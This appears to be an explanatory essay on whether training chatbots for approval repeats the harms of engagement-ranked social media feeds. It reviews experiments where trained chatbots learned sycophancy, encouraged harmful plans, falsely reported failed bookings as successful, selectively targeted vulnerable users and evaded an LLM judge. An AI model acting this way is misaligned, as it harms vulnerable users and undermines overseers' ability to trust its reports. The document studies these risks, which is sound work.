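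People don't always prefer the better feed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an online experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues. First, 500 people voted on 72 short posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, read three posts chosen by one of five methods, and stated their beliefs again. Posts approved by the reader's own political side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated them as more insightful. Posts approved by both sides increased agreement in some cases, and posts chosen to improve the group's accuracy did improve it.

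Seeing three posts in a survey is very different from using a feed every day, and participants could not leave for another site. But the result suggests a problem that a toxicity test would not detect. People can easily notice that a feed is unpleasant, and may be glad when it improves. They are much less likely to notice that a satisfying post has misled them, so a platform that corrects this may get lower ratings.

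### When hiding toxic posts reduced use

The main evidence for a trade-off comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). In the summer of 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For about half of them, the extension spent six weeks hiding every post and comment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 for toxicity, which roughly means that three in ten human raters would call it toxic. This removed about 7% of the content the platforms served these participants and lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

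Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 6.8%. Time on Twitter did not change significantly, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of nearly 10%. People opened Twitter less often, and they saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Hidden ads explain almost none of the drop in ads, because the team counted them too.

These losses could simply reflect a disrupted feed, so the researchers also tested directly whether toxicity attracts people. In a survey, they showed 4,120 people a set of posts and varied how many of the posts were toxic. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, an increase of 18%. But people don't necessarily like the toxic posts they click on. There were signs that participants wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral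 ones, while profanity without hate made no significant difference.

Much of the lost time went to competitors. People whose feeds had toxic posts removed spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, which is about as much time as they had cut from Facebook and YouTube together. If only one company removes toxic posts, it may therefore lose usage that it would have kept if its rivals had done the same.

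*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit in which hiding toxic posts for six weeks, surprisingly, worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations (standard error 0.05). The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. In one comparison group, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random and mental health didn't change, so gaps in the feed can't explain the harm. Hiding toxic posts also increased loneliness, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers suggest that people learn what those around them are talking about even from an acquaintance's nasty posts.

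This doesn't mean toxic posts are good for people in general. Piccardi and colleagues found that participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling when hostile posts were further down. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving toxic posts down had no measurable effect on well-being. Moving posts down may affect people differently from removing them, since someone who scrolls far enough can still find a post that was moved down.

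### What short tests can miss

Suppose a new ranking makes people spend 5% more time on a site but causes an extra 1% of users to leave each month. After two weeks, total use is still between 4% and 5% higher, and the ranking looks like a success. After five months the gain is gone, and after a year total use is about 7% lower (1.05 × 0.99¹² ≈ 0.93). A short test could also exaggerate how much use is lost by removing arguments, because people may miss them at first and then get used to a quieter feed.

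Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. Piccardi's participants had the altered feed for a week, and the toxicity-hiding experiment lasted six weeks, so both were too short to show much about the long run. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted long enough, but only 5,294 of its 9,386 participants still had the extension in mid-January. A platform can do better by keeping a small random group on the old ranking for a year or more after everyone else has switched. The platform sees all of its users' activity, including on phones, so it can compare how many people in each group eventually leave.

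Signals other than engagement can give an earlier warning. According to an industry review that Stray and colleagues cite, people's answers about their recent experiences on a platform shift more readily with ranking changes than their answers about broader attitudes. In their experiment, Add News left combined time almost unchanged while people's reported experiences got worse, so a company that measured only time would have missed the decline. Platforms can also use such signals in the ranking itself. X's Community Notes selects notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, and Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments. But these signals need testing too. Diverse Approval applies the same idea, using a language model to predict what each side would value, and it reduced time on X more than any other ranking did, without measurably reducing polarization.

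### How steep the trade-off is, and for whom

Platforms seem able to make modest changes to their feeds without losing much user time. Reordering or replacing part of the feed changed combined time by a few percent at most, whereas Facebook and Instagram users spent much less time on those platforms when researchers replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed in 2020. The modest changes also had small benefits, of one or two points on a 100-point scale. No experiment has shown that a platform could remove most of the hostility from its feed and lose as little user time.

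Facebook seems to have more to lose than X. Its users spent less time there when researchers hid toxic posts and when they reordered the feed, and a company that sells ads is unlikely to ignore a loss of 5% to 9%. On X, reordering didn't clearly reduce time spent in one experiment and mostly increased it in another. The effect also varied by group. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, combined time fell by about 0.7 minutes a day among women but not men, and by a similar amount among non-Democrats but not Democrats, although the difference by party is less certain.

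All of these figures come from volunteers, mostly people using a desktop browser. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit 9,386 participants, who leaned Democratic and were relatively well educated. Changing the ranking for all users would also change what people write. In the toxicity-hiding experiment, participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, so their friends would have seen less toxicity too. This would probably increase the benefit, but it could raise or lower use, since some people would be relieved and others would find less to argue about.

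## When appeal and harm rise together, and what carries over from feeds to chatbots

Ranking by engagement promotes hostile posts only where they draw the reactions that the ranking formula counts. Similarly, training a chatbot for appeal makes harmful replies more common if users like them better than the other replies the chatbot might have given, and rarer if users like them less.

### The covariance condition

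Developers who train a chatbot on a reward usually penalize it for drifting from the original model, because a model that pursues the reward without limit can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard form of this training (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). With appeal as the reward, the training looks for the model that maximizes

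average appeal − (1/b) × drift

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives reply y, p(y) is the same probability for the new model, and drift is the average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the new model's replies. The number b is the optimization pressure, and a larger b gives the penalty less weight.

At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. If a(y) is the appeal of reply y, this means that a(y) − (1/b) × log(p(y) / p₀(y)) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives

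p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(b × a(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training reweights the original replies in proportion to e^(b × appeal).

Now let h(y) be 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The expected harm H is then the share of replies that are harmful:

H = Σ p₀(y) h(y) e^(b × a(y)) / Σ p₀(y) e^(b × a(y))

Differentiating this fraction with respect to b gives

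dH/db = E[h × a] − E[h] × E[a] = Cov(h, a)

where E is an average over the replies of the current model, meaning the one that training has reached at pressure b. The covariance is positive when harmful replies have more appeal than the rest. Because h is either 0 or 1, it also equals

H × (1 − H) × (average appeal of harmful replies − average appeal of harmless replies)

The gap in appeal between harmful and harmless replies determines whether training makes harmful replies more or less common. The speed of the change also depends on how often the model already gives harmful replies, so a model that almost never gives them changes slowly at first. Real training only approximates this, because reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and a model can't adjust each reply separately.

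### A worked example

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they feel fine and have decided to stop taking their heart medication. The chatbot might answer that they may feel fine because of the medication and should talk to their doctor first. It might say that anyone would get tired of taking pills every day, which validates the feeling without endorsing the plan. Or it might congratulate them on trusting their body. The table's figures for the original shares and the appeal of each reply are invented.

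| Reply | Appeal | Share before training | Share at b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest correction | 0.4 | 60% | 28% |
| Harmless validation | 0.6 | 35% | 44% |
| Validation of the harmful plan | 0.9 | 5% | 28% |

The harmful share grows slowly at first, by about 2 percentage points per unit of b. By b = 5 it is growing by nearly 8 points per unit, because the model gives the harmful reply more often and so the reply's high appeal has more effect. At b = 10 the share reaches 70%.

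If users find the congratulation glib and its appeal is only 0.3, the same training at b = 5 reduces the harmful share to about 2%. The outcome therefore depends on what users find appealing, which no one can work out from the training method.

Users also differ in what appeals to them. Suppose the harmful reply has an appeal of 0.3 for 98% of users and 0.9 for the other 2%, and the chatbot can tell the groups apart from what they write. It then gives the harmful reply about 2% of the time to the majority and about 28% to the minority. Across all users, the share of harmful replies falls from 5% to 2.4%, so a company looking only at the average would see an improvement. The next section describes a training experiment with a vulnerable 2% of users.

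A penalty can outweigh the appeal of harmful replies. If developers subtract 0.5 from the reward for each one, their share at b = 5 is about 3%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops a behaviour from growing, which is about 0.4 in this example. But a penalty works only on harm that the developers measure. If their detector misses half of the harmful replies, the harmful share rises to 17.5%, and more than nine in ten of the remaining harmful replies are of the kind it misses. Overt praise for a bad plan is fairly easy to detect, but an answer that endorses the plan through what it leaves out is much harder to tell from a neutral one.

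### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured such gaps in real reward models. In their prompts, a user asked a factual question and either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

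The team then generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, which is another way to optimize for a reward. As they chose from more replies, the chosen reply became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had already scored higher than correction, and less sycophantic on the others. Correction had scored higher on most prompts, yet the model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

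Average scores can mislead when optimization is strong. Suppose every harmless reply has an appeal of 1, while nine in ten harmful replies have an appeal of 0 and the tenth has 3. Harmful replies average only 0.3, so gentle training makes them rarer. But the exponential gives the highest scores more weight as b grows, and once b passes about 1, harmful replies are more common than they were before training. Shapira and colleagues use the mirror image of this case to prove that such reversals are possible. A short trial run could therefore look safe even though the full training run would not be.

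Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes a chatbot more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the replies. A user who is wrong about something may prefer a reply that repeats the mistake, while an independent rater who knows the right answer has less reason to. If the conjecture is right, engagement signals are a particularly risky source of rewards, since hearts, thumbs and return visits all come from the person who wrote the prompt.

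### When more use means less value

The harms discussed so far are visible in a single reply. People can also be worse off because they use a product more than they want to. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They give the example of a guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips but may hope the host won't refill it.

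In the model, a user receives a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and has an impulsive and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self carries on to the next one without thinking. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gains v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected session length T and the expected benefit S to the reflective self are

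T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the reflective self is still interested. The second covers the items the impulsive self adds afterwards, which lengthen the session and leave the user worse off. If S would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and p = 0. Sessions then last two items on average, and the benefit is 4. The platform tests one change that keeps the reflective self interested for longer (q = 0.75) and another that makes the content more moreish (p = 2/3). Both double the average session to four items, but the first raises the benefit to 8 and the second cuts it to 2. An A/B test that measures only session length can't distinguish the two changes. If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, sessions reach six items at p = 0.8, where the benefit is zero, and beyond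 that point the user quits.

Sessions can also get longer because people need more time to get what they came for. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over five replies would have the same effect.

All of this can happen even if the company isn't greedy. The platform in the model wants to benefit its users, but it relies on session length because it can't observe the benefit. It can learn more by asking some users how worthwhile their sessions were. If the reported benefit rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

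The end of a chatbot session may be too early to ask users for a rating, because advice can seem good until someone acts on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, describe a system that collects a rating around the time of the conversation and asks again after it detects an event that may be related. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) instead varies the question, randomly assigning 198 people to choose between pairs of replies either by their ordinary preference or with self-discovery in mind. If the two groups choose differently, a reward based on ordinary preference misses something people would value on reflection.

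Users can push an algorithm towards what they value, but only by using it less. In the model from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), if the less rewarding content holds someone's attention twice as long, they must refuse it more than half the time before offering something better holds more of their attention overall.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Several had stopped therapy because of its cost. Participants valued an immediate listener who didn't judge them, but they also described dependency and one-sided validation. Many kept using the chatbot despite these worries, which may have been reasonable given their options. Their return visits therefore show that the chatbot was better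 than the alternatives available to them, but not that it was as good as it could have been. The study recruited only people who already used chatbots this way at least once a week, so it can't show how common such reliance is.

### The argument from feeds to chatbots

The case that chatbots will repeat the history of social media runs roughly as follows:

1. Ranking by engagement showed people more hostile content than a chronological feed did, and people didn't prefer the political posts it chose.
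2. Nobody had to intend this, because hostile content drew the reactions that the ranking rewarded.
3. Companies train and select chatbots using similar signals, such as ratings and return visits.
4. Some harmful replies get better signals than the harmless replies a chatbot could give instead.
5. Training on these signals will therefore make such replies more common, unless something else holds them back.

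William Brady, who led the Bluesky experiment with three feeds, and Eli Finkel, a psychologist at the same university, argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that the business model matters more than the technology. They reason that a free product funded by advertising has to hold people's attention, and challenging people seldom does. ChatGPT began showing ads to free users in February 2026, and within six weeks the ads were bringing in over $100 million on an annual basis. OpenAI maintains that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is that design decisions will gradually come to favour time spent. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) draws the same lesson from social media and adds that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy if it increases use.

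The results of Milli and colleagues support the claim about feeds for Twitter, but the evidence from Facebook and Instagram is more mixed. The argument's weakest assumption is that harmful chatbot replies get better signals. Testing it requires evidence from chatbots rather than feeds, because people reply to infuriating posts even when they hate them, which reveals little about whether someone will give bad advice a thumbs up.

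### Which differences matter

A feed can only select posts that someone has written, while a chatbot composes its replies. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* likens a platform choosing from a vast supply of content to a host who could engineer chips so that guests eat as many as possible. A chatbot is even more like this host, because training can find appealing wording that nobody has posted. This strengthens the inference from feeds to chatbots, but it also gives developers an option that platforms lack. They can train the chatbot to write replies that are both accurate and likeable, which narrows the gap in appeal between harmful and harmless replies.

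Much of the harm from feeds happens in public, where arguments draw in other users and writers learn what provokes them. A private chat has no audience, so the findings about outrage don't carry over directly, and training a chatbot for appeal is more likely to produce flattery and dependence than anger. Privacy doesn't make harm less likely, and it makes harm harder to notice, because other users can't contradict a false reply they never see and outside researchers can't easily collect it.

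Sources disagree about how much chatbots adapt to each person. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, writes that feeds are tailored to each user, while chatbots behave much the same for everyone until they have some context. Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that the most widely used chatbots steered people away from extreme positions on average, even when they had information about the user's politics. UnHerd (2026) calls the analysis questionable at best by social science standards.

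*AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The users were language models posing as people with various political views, which they didn't state outright. The chatbots also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. The effect was strongest with extreme personas. This is compatible with the Financial Times result, because a chatbot that starts near the centre and moves partway towards a hardliner is still more moderate than the hardliner. Both studies examined finished products, so neither shows what training for appeal would add.

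Adaptation strengthens the inference because it lets a chatbot give harmful replies only to the users who like them, as in the example with a 2% minority. Chatbots also increasingly remember earlier conversations, and CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) warns that this could insulate people from the truth. Matthews concedes that sycophancy in long conversations is the main reason for doubt, though he thinks the risk of large payouts to people who have been hurt is pushing companies to reduce it.

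Paying customers might reward usefulness instead. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) argues that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to be accurate. This is persuasive for work, where subscribers notice when code fails or a figure is wrong, but less so for personal advice, because someone who ends a friendship on a chatbot's encouragement may never find out that the advice was poor. The company also earns money from a renewed subscription whatever the customer's reason for renewing. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing favours quick, frictionless conversations over long-term outcomes.

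Economic models don't settle the matter either. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI service that decides when to show ads to people who may later subscribe. The policy that earns the most also maximizes welfare, except where the difference in revenue is small. But welfare here includes the company's subscription income, so the result doesn't guarantee that users do well.

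Safety training weakens the inference most clearly for dangerous requests. If the harmful reply in the worked example had started at 0.1% instead of 5%, with harmless validating replies making up the difference, the same training would have raised it only to about 0.7%. That sevenfold increase would still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Safety training offers less protection against flattery and one-sided advice, which chatbots already produce more often, as Claude does when giving relationship advice.

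### What experiments on models should find

If the covariance condition describes real training, researchers should be able to predict before training whether harmful replies will become more or less common. They can sample replies from the current model, label the harmful ones, and compare their rewards with those of the other replies. Harm should increase on prompts where the harmful replies score higher and decrease where they score lower, at least under mild pressure. If harmful replies became more common under mild pressure despite scoring lower, something other than the reward would have to be causing the increase.

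When the gaps in reward are similar, training should change behaviour most where the model is about equally likely to give either response. Training for appeal should therefore make the model agree with false beliefs and questionable plans before it affects whether the model refuses plainly dangerous requests. Adding a safety reward should protect only against the harms that reward measures. Results should also differ between groups of users, so experiments that report only an average may miss effects on the people most at risk. Training on ratings from the users who wrote the prompts should produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent people.

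The condition makes no direct prediction about models that developers fine-tune only to sound warmer, because that training doesn't reward replies for their appeal. If such models still agree with more false beliefs, it is probably because language models associate a warm manner with agreement. Removing engagement signals from the reward would not prevent the increase.

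## Models trained directly on approval or audience response

Chai Research and Meta have optimized chatbots for the reactions of real users, and both got more of the reactions they wanted. Neither measured harm in much detail. Researchers who did measure harm closely mostly used language models in place of users, so the strength of their evidence depends on how well those models imitate people.

### Training on real reactions

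Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company turned its users' behaviour into a reward. They trained a small model to predict whether a user would keep writing after a reply, and whether the user would press the button to get a different one. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the model scored best.

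The team tested several versions of this reward for thirty days, each on a separate group of new users. Compared with no reward, a version that predicted whether the user would keep writing made conversations 23.6% longer and raised the share of users who returned on day 30 by 12.1%. A version that predicted whether the user would accept the reply made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised this retention rate by 24.7%, and combining the two raised it by 30.3%. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide to retention, which was the company's goal.

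Chai tracked conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention. None of these shows whether the chatbot flattered users more or made them dependent on it.

Han and colleagues did measure some side effects of adding hearts to the reward for Meta's assistant. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version that put a smaller weight on hearts and 28% more to the one that put a larger weight on them. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% in the first version and about 16% in the second. Safety scores also fell about equally in both versions, even though the reward included safety. The safety scores mainly cover replies to dangerous requests, so they don't show whether the assistant also endorsed more false beliefs or bad plans.

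The clearest change was a harmless increase in goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger one, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye to people who had only just greeted it. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, so rewarding approval can work against longer conversations.

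In an experiment on personalized chatbots, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of these people talked to the original model and several altered versions without knowing which was which. They rated the fine-tuned versions 4 to 6 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, an automatic grader scored these versions 0.50 points higher than the original for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for acting as a friend.

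Among replies of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. Specific, tailored content raised ratings about twice as much, and fine-tuning increased both. If these estimates are taken at face value, specificity accounts for about 2 points of the fine-tuned versions' lead and sycophancy for about 1. Training on approval therefore made the chatbot both more useful and more sycophantic.

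### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

Nobody could ethically let a chatbot practise on people with addictions to find out whether it learns to encourage them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, therefore simulated the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

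1. The chatbot holds 160 conversations, each starting from a different situation.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The ten conversations with the highest ratings count as a thumbs up, and the ten with the lowest as a thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated chatbot then starts again from step 1.

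The team stopped when ratings no longer rose. It ran the experiment in four settings, with thousands of opening situations in each:

- *Therapy talk.* Users describe a temptation, such as gambling or drinking, and give high ratings to a chatbot that supports it. The chatbot learned to encourage them. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.
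- *Booking help.* The chatbot tries to book something like a flight or a hotel, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users give low ratings if the chatbot admits this. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should go at all.
- *Advice on actions.* Users are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. Those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
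- *Political questions.* Users reveal their views through the way they ask. The chatbot agreed with them fairly often even before training, and learned to agree with extreme views as well.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. That direction is unsurprising, since the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, but how little safety training did to prevent it is more informative. The original chatbot rarely behaved harmfully in most of these settings, and the training method only reinforced whichever of the chatbot's own replies scored well, with no special way of finding harmful ones.

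### How the chatbot singled out 2% of users

In these first runs, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations. Many people who ask for help with a gambling problem would be annoyed if a chatbot told them to keep playing. The researchers therefore created a mixed population in which most users gave high ratings to sound advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement to gamble. Before each conversation, the chatbot received a short profile of the user, similar to the notes kept by a chatbot with a memory feature. The profiles suggested that users in the minority were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users were independent.

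Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this because the profiles distinguished the two groups. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change, probably because their prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behavior.

A chatbot can also learn to target users by a trait unrelated to vulnerability. In another run, half of the users rewarded harm, and the profiles of the two groups differed only in favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans when the user liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that telling a model someone is gullible may make it more careful at first.

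The team also removed the profiles and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell the groups apart only from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and 20% of those with other users. When the cues are poor, a chatbot trained this way also behaves harmfully toward people who never rewarded harm.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check. When the researchers let a trained version write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

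### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on therapy talk, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then had a different model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another variant, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no variant worked best in every case.

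Using a judge to filter out harmful conversations failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking help, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of their plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge mostly failed to flag this, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

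The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk in training models to tell the truth, because the training can reward deception that is harder to detect. In both cases, as in the heart medication example, training can favour the harmful replies that developers miss.

### How much depends on the simulation

One objection to these results is that the users were language models following a script and the chatbots were small. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small by current standards. They argue that real users could have the same effect even if only a small minority rewarded harmful replies. Some people like having their views confirmed, and many will rate advice before they discover its consequences. The team also cites a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human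 feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions.

This reply is strongest for booking help. Almost any user who can't see the error will be happier with a false confirmation, at least until they try to travel. The reply is weakest for advice on actions, where the simulated users enjoyed whatever harmful action they tried. Williams and colleagues themselves call that setup unrealistic.

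The reply also leaves out how little feedback real users give. The simulated users rated every reply, while Meta's users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were vulnerable and used hearts as often as everyone else, about 20 messages in a million would have a heart from a vulnerable user. Meta's training set contained about 100,000 messages with hearts, so about 2,000 might come from vulnerable users, and many of those might be good replies. It is not known whether a chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users from so few examples.

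Kirk and colleagues tested simulated users by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real people did, and sycophancy raised a chatbot's chance of coming first by about as much as it did with real people. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating in only 32% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. People's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. Simulated users therefore seem fairly good at showing whether people reward sycophancy on average, but poor at showing which people do. Targeting depends on these individual differences, so the 2% result shows what training can do if such users exist and leave recognizable cues, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

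In a follow-up study of model size, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings to 11 older open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harm, and the team measured how much more harmful each model became towards them than towards the rest. Larger models showed a narrower gap in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but a wider one in advice on actions (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

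The difference came partly from what the models were told about their role and users. In therapy talk, the instructions described a therapist, and the profile stated that the user was easy to persuade. Larger models responded to this more cautiously. In the advice setting, the chatbot was a general assistant and had to infer from the user's tone that they wanted validation. Larger models were better at detecting and exploiting that tone. They no longer did more harm in a version of the advice setting changed to resemble therapy talk in these respects.

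Safety training did provide some protection in therapy talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The training method may also have helped. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model that rarely wrote harmful replies had few to reinforce. Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations out of 160, which gave a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data.

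### Competing for an audience

The same pressure exists when a model writes for an audience instead of chatting with one person. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The readers had short biographies, some of them based on film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

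The researchers fine-tuned each model on the texts that most readers preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what the readers would say about the texts. After this training, Qwen beat its untrained version in 50.5% of choices in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% in social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. GPT-4o then checked the texts for harmful content, and the table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with the second method.

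| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Relative change | Llama before | Llama after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | +40% | 2.28 | 2.60 | +14% |
| Disinformation in campaign texts | 5.70 | 7.23 | +27% | 5.08 | 6.41 | +26% |
| Populist language in campaign texts | 26.69 | 29.87 | +12% | 23.02 | 24.97 | +8% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | +189% | 7.78 | 5.53 | −29% |
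| Encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | +16% | 0.98 | 1.37 | +40% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even as its posts became more popular. Some of the large percentage increases come from small counts. Each model wrote 1,024 texts per task, so Qwen's 40% increase in misrepresentation means about 13 flagged pitches instead of 9, and its pitches were hardly more successful than before. Qwen's social media disinformation rose more, from about 17 posts to 49.

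GPT-4o checked for disinformation only by looking for numbers in a text that weren't in the source. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. This test would have missed a false story without any numbers, and it would have counted a correct figure as disinformation if the source didn't include it.

For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs gains and harms from different training runs, so it doesn't show the trade-off within any single run. For example, it reports Llama's gain in votes in the election task alongside Qwen's increase in disinformation.

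El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models' texts won by similar or larger margins, but the results on harm were weaker. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in campaign texts didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Chance may also have affected the results more than the reported error margins indicate. The untrained Qwen model's disinformation rate on social media was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, although readers had no influence on what it wrote before training.

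Real people also preferred the trained model's writing. In a survey with 38 valid respondents, they chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), about the same margin as with simulated readers. Only a small minority of the descriptions were misleading, so the result doesn't show that people preferred those. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, so training models on their feedback might reduce the harm.

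### Which predictions hold

If the covariance condition is right, training should make a behavior more common when it earns more reward than the alternatives, whether or not it is harmful. The clearest confirmation is Meta's result on goodbyes, because the researchers could compare how goodbyes were linked to hearts in the data with how their frequency changed after training. The sycophancy in Kirk and colleagues' experiment also fits. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou didn't report whether readers preferred texts with invented numbers, so the condition could explain both Qwen's increase and Llama's decrease, but neither result tests it.

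Ratings should favour sycophancy more when they come from the people who wrote the prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 11 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 9 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Agreement was often appropriate, because many users were right.

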